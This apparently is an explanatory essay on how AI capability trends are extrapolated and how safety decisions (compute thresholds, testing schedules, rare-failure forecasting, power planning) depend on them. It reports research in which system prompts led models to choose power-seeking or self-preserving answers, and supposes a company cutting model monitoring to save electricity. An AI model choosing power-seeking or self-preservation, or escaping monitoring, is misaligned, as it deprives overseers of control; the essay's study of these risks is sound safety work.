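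This comparison is rough. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 32 to 106 minutes, so the prediction could be from 4 to 13 hours. METR had also warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones. On the revised tasks of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Going from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about five months, but the report that gives the 27-hour figure also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time is more reliable when it is calculated from models that METR has measured on the same tasks.

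The growth rate seems to be more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. A consistent error in the estimates of human working time could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but like an error in a coefficient, it would leave the slope unchanged. The slope would change, however, if METR had recruited more skilled people for the longer tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

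In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easy to achieve. The later growth came in the range where difficulty rises with task length, which suggests that the real speed-up was larger than the doubling times imply.

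### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not ratios.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record.

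OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 167 by early November 2026. The actual best score, 174, is about half a year ahead of that trend. A single score is often uncertain by around 3 points in each direction, so the gap of about 7 points is hard to dismiss as noise, but it is too small to establish a new long-term rate.

### Why progress became faster

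Part of the apparent speed-up comes from changes to the tests. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although neither model had changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. But even on the original tasks, models released from 2024 onward improved faster than the long-run trend, and the Epoch index shows a similar change using different tests.

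**More compute** contributes throughout, but steady growth in compute would ordinarily produce steady progress, so it can't alone explain why progress sped up. Compute for reinforcement learning is an exception because it started small enough to grow much faster. If it was 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, it could grow about 27-fold before matching it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued on these grounds that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. By November 2026, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, the same rate the essay had reported.

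The timing of the acceleration fits the arrival of new methods well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, including its own index and METR's time horizons, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of growth in reinforcement learning and in compute per answer, because all three changed within a few months.

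The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected reinforcement learning to have a larger effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024, but that scaling up reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump.

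**Help from AI** is the newest explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, and that AI's contribution to research was probably the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the interval for this estimate was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes. A LessWrong user redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well.

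In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats ability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of progress would require efficiency to improve three times as fast. Because research also needs computing power for experiments, she estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve this, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries ran out.

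If the benefit of a method depends on compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, part of what looks like faster research may come from running existing methods at larger scale. These explanations therefore overlap, and a trend over time can't show how much each contributed. A compute threshold written into law will correspond to different levels of ability as methods improve.

These trends also all mainly describe tasks whose answers a program can check. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

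Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from index scores with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Messier tasks and a different way of measuring them could explain why the companies' figures were lower. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. A difference in growth rate would matter more to forecasters, because the gap between test results and real work would widen every year, but four months of data from one company are too few to establish such a difference.

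## Safety decisions that rely on extrapolation

Lawmakers and developers often have to choose safeguards for AI models before anyone has tested the models. They extrapolate from smaller, older or less heavily used systems to decide which models a law covers, when to test for dangerous abilities and how much electricity to secure, and to estimate whether a rare failure is likely after release.

### Compute thresholds in law

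The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires transparency, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A US executive order, since revoked, also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

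These thresholds carry forward an assumption about how much ability a given amount of compute produces, even though they are not forecasts. The EU's number dates from 2023. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a developer in 2026 needs 3.7 × 10^23 operations to match what 10^25 achieved in 2023. If efficiency instead improves by 30 percent a year, as Cotra assumed in 2020, the developer needs 4.6 × 10^24. Both figures are below the threshold, but they differ by a factor of 12 after three years.

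The largest training runs have grown well past the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Governments might struggle to supervise that many models.

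A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while models below it reach abilities that once required much more compute. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but exclude more of the capable models, while lowering it would include them but add many harmless ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the European Commission had not committed to one. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

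Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on how operations are counted. Pretraining Qwen3-235B-A22B on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the EU threshold, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Counting all 235 billion parameters instead of the 22 billion active ones gives 5.1 × 10^25, about five times the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how to count operations in different kinds of system. Regulators have no independent technical means of checking the totals that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

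Neither law's threshold counts the compute a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but a model that achieved it would fall below both thresholds.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason for using thresholds is that they easily, if imperfectly, pick out potentially dangerous models for further attention. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that thresholds also put little burden on industry, because only a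 few companies can afford frontier training runs and each does one or two a year.

This is a good defense of a threshold near the frontier. A filter doesn't need a stable exponent, since it only has to rank models roughly by the attention they deserve. But missing a dangerous model below the threshold, which may then get no outside attention, is much worse than flagging a harmless one, whose developer only has to complete an assessment and some paperwork. The defense also weakens every year that the threshold stays the same. *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges part of this problem, stating that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might come to pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

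### When developers test their models

Developers' safety policies have to set how much a model can improve before it needs new tests for dangerous abilities. Some have defined this limit in terms of effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a full round of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the earlier model would have gained from four times as much training compute. It also called for full testing after six months of improvements made after training, because Anthropic had no way to convert these into effective compute.

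The rule assumes that dangerous abilities grow gradually enough for testers to notice them within one fourfold step. Over a step of that size (0.6 orders of magnitude), an error of 0.05 in an exponent changes a forecast by 7 percent. But success on a task can change faster. In the earlier example of a task that needs 20 correct tokens, making the third model four times larger would raise its success rate from 1.8 to 7 percent.

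Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for the company to know how large it should be. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked for informal forecasts of how models would perform by the next round of tests and described such forecasting as an open research question.

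The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer sets a compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analyzed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

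A calendar schedule works well only if the pace of progress stays fairly steady. The same policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined partly as doubling the rate of progress. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each initially grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth a year. The table applies these rates to the old and new rules.

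| | 9-fold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Increase in three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Increase in six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

At the faster rate, a six-month gap between reports would allow more growth than the old sixfold buffer. The fourfold rule would have brought the next tests forward automatically. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. With the same starting rate of 9-fold a year, that interval implies 4-fold to 27-fold growth in six months.

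The extra analyses partly make up for the fixed schedule, and Anthropic also publishes a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) with new releases. But an extra analysis is due only if someone judges that a model is significantly more capable. A numerical trigger leaves less room for a judgment that suits the company, although effective compute was hard to measure.

Other developers also mix measurements, dates and judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found rules on the timing of tests in nine of twelve published policies. The South Korean company Naver aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and uses the amount of computing as one indicator of performance.

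Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small, so the policy doesn't assume a constant rate of progress. However, the condition for reassessing an updated model has become narrower. In the 2025 version that METR quotes, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough. Under the 2026 version, Google DeepMind must also believe the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

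When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based only on training compute would miss such improvements. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, unlike OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet legal requirements.

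OpenAI had to act on a threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a few days of tests on Astra, an upcoming model, led the company to conclude that it could no longer rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a critical level calls for safeguards even during development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still paused until they met stricter security requirements. The tests detected the ability before release, but a developer that learns of a dangerous ability only by measuring it has to build some safeguards after the model exists.

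### Forecasting rare harmful behavior

A failure that happens once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but a widely used model may get a million queries in minutes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from a small test. The method measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did, because a request the model refuses once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer on another attempt.

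The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

1. Collect m queries like those the model will receive after release. For each, estimate the probability p of a harmful output, either by generating many answers or by reading the model's own probability for a particular wording.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean higher probabilities.
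3. Take the ten highest scores and note the fraction S of queries that score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative. For many kinds of distribution, extreme-value theory predicts that the far end has this shape, known as a Gumbel tail.
5. Among n queries, the worst should be about as extreme as the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
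6. Convert this score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For the worst query, −ln p falls as a power law in the number of queries. OpenAI extrapolated a similar quantity, the negative logarithm of the pass rate, to predict GPT-4's coding ability.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 percent of queries in a test of 1,000 each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is this minimum chance, each tenfold increase in queries lowers −ln p by a third. The last three rows are extrapolations.

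| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer to that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. Based on the probabilities, though, someone who tries a million different queries should expect to find one that gets a harmful answer about one in every 15 times it is sent.

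Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries to draw out the information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They also tested whether different system prompts (a business's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

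The table shows the ratio between forecast and result, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |
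| Share of system prompts causing misaligned choices | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The extreme-value method was much better throughout, and it improved with more data. For the worst query, its typical error fell from about 100-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the 6-fold error in the second row to 2.4-fold.

Even so, these errors are large for a safety decision. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the 47-fold average describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 2,500-fold on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio often meant a small absolute difference, but even a small difference matters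 when a model answers billions of queries.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They looked for cases where no query in the small test succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this correctly 75 percent of the time. However, sampling takes a lot of computation, and 100 answers per query cannot reliably detect probabilities far below 1 percent.

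The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. The researchers expect that predictions for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they tested. In the invented example, the forecast for a billion queries is a 45 percent chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer. An error of 0.05 in the exponent would change that to 20 or 67 percent, depending on the direction of the error.

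The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This is reasonable for ordinary use that changes little from month to month, but it is a poor assumption for attackers, who learn from failed attempts and share what works. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a model without a needed safeguard, while one that is too high would delay a useful model or make it refuse harmless requests.

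### Planning electricity supply

Data centers need power connections that can take years to build, so companies and utilities have to estimate demand well before they know which models will run. A simple estimate is the number of queries times the energy each one uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, so a billion queries a day would need an average of 13 megawatts (MW). The middle half of their estimates, 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours, gives 7 to 25 MW, almost a fourfold range before any growth.

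Projecting the estimate forward means assuming that answer length, the mix of models and chip efficiency either stay constant or change at known rates. Changes in usage alone can make the projection wrong. The number of tokens Google processes each month rose 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. Someone who had expected it to double would have been too low by a factor of 3.3, though more efficient models or chips could have offset some of the extra energy use.

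Whether a site is large enough can also depend on the exponent. Suppose a company uses 2 MW to run a model with 8 billion parameters and wants to serve the same number of tokens with a model that has 400 billion parameters, all of them active. It can rent a site with a 90 MW connection now or wait several years for a larger one. Monitoring the model for dangerous behavior adds to the load. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored, although the share varies widely.

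| Exponent of energy against model size | Power for the model | Power with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 23 MW | 27 MW |
| 0.91 | 70 MW | 84 MW |
| 1.00 | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| 1.10 | 148 MW | 177 MW |

The first two exponents come from the small models described earlier. For larger models the exponent may approach 1, or exceed it because of communication between chips. With an exponent of 0.91, the company would rent the site and have 6 MW to spare, but with 1.00 it would be 30 MW short. An error of 0.09 therefore changes the decision, even though the new model is only 50 times larger.

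The company would then have to serve fewer users, run a smaller model or buy expensive temporary power. It might also be tempted to reduce monitoring, which would free as much as 20 MW without losing any customers. A mistake in an energy forecast could therefore weaken a safeguard. If the company overestimated demand instead, it would pay for power lines and equipment that stand idle.

Usage growth could still matter more than the exponent. At the rate Google reported, about ten weeks of growth in tokens would make as much difference as raising the exponent from 0.91 to 1.00.

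### Making extrapolation safer

Before renting the site, the company could test an intermediate-sized model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.91 predicts 7.2 times the small model's energy per token, and an exponent of 1.00 predicts 8.75 times. The gap of about 22 percent is large enough to measure, but the company would need to repeat the test, because Chkir and colleagues' two measurements of one model differed by a quarter. It should also use the same software and batch sizes as the planned service. A model of this size needs more than one A100, so the test would include some of the energy used for communication between chips.

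The remaining extrapolation would be only 5.7-fold, and an error of 0.05 in the exponent would change the result by 9 percent over that range. Intermediate training runs help in the same way. A developer who refits the line after every tenfold increase doesn't have to extrapolate over the whole range at once.

Such runs also give a developer the chance to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Pausing to test smaller models takes time and compute, and it can't rule out a change that begins only at the largest scale. It works best when the last model tested is close in size to the largest one.

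Forecasters should also record a range, not only their best estimate, before they see the result. Mlodozeniec and Frei's work on near-best fits shows why the range should include other curves that fit the data about equally well. In the electricity example, exponents from 0.90 to 1.10 give 68 to 148 MW without monitoring. Knowing that the site is too small whenever the exponent exceeds 0.97 is more useful for the decision than a central estimate of 100 MW. For dangerous abilities, a developer can check whether its safeguards would be adequate at the high end of the range. If they would not, it needs better safeguards or an earlier test.

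A change of method calls for new tests even if training compute hasn't changed. One small run with the new method is not enough, because its advantage may grow with scale, as the transformer's did over LSTMs. Runs at several sizes can show whether the slope of the scaling curve has changed as well as its height.

Developers can keep testing a model after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer among the queries the model receives, and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. A developer could then correct the forecast as users' behavior changes, and add safeguards or withdraw the model before the predicted failure.
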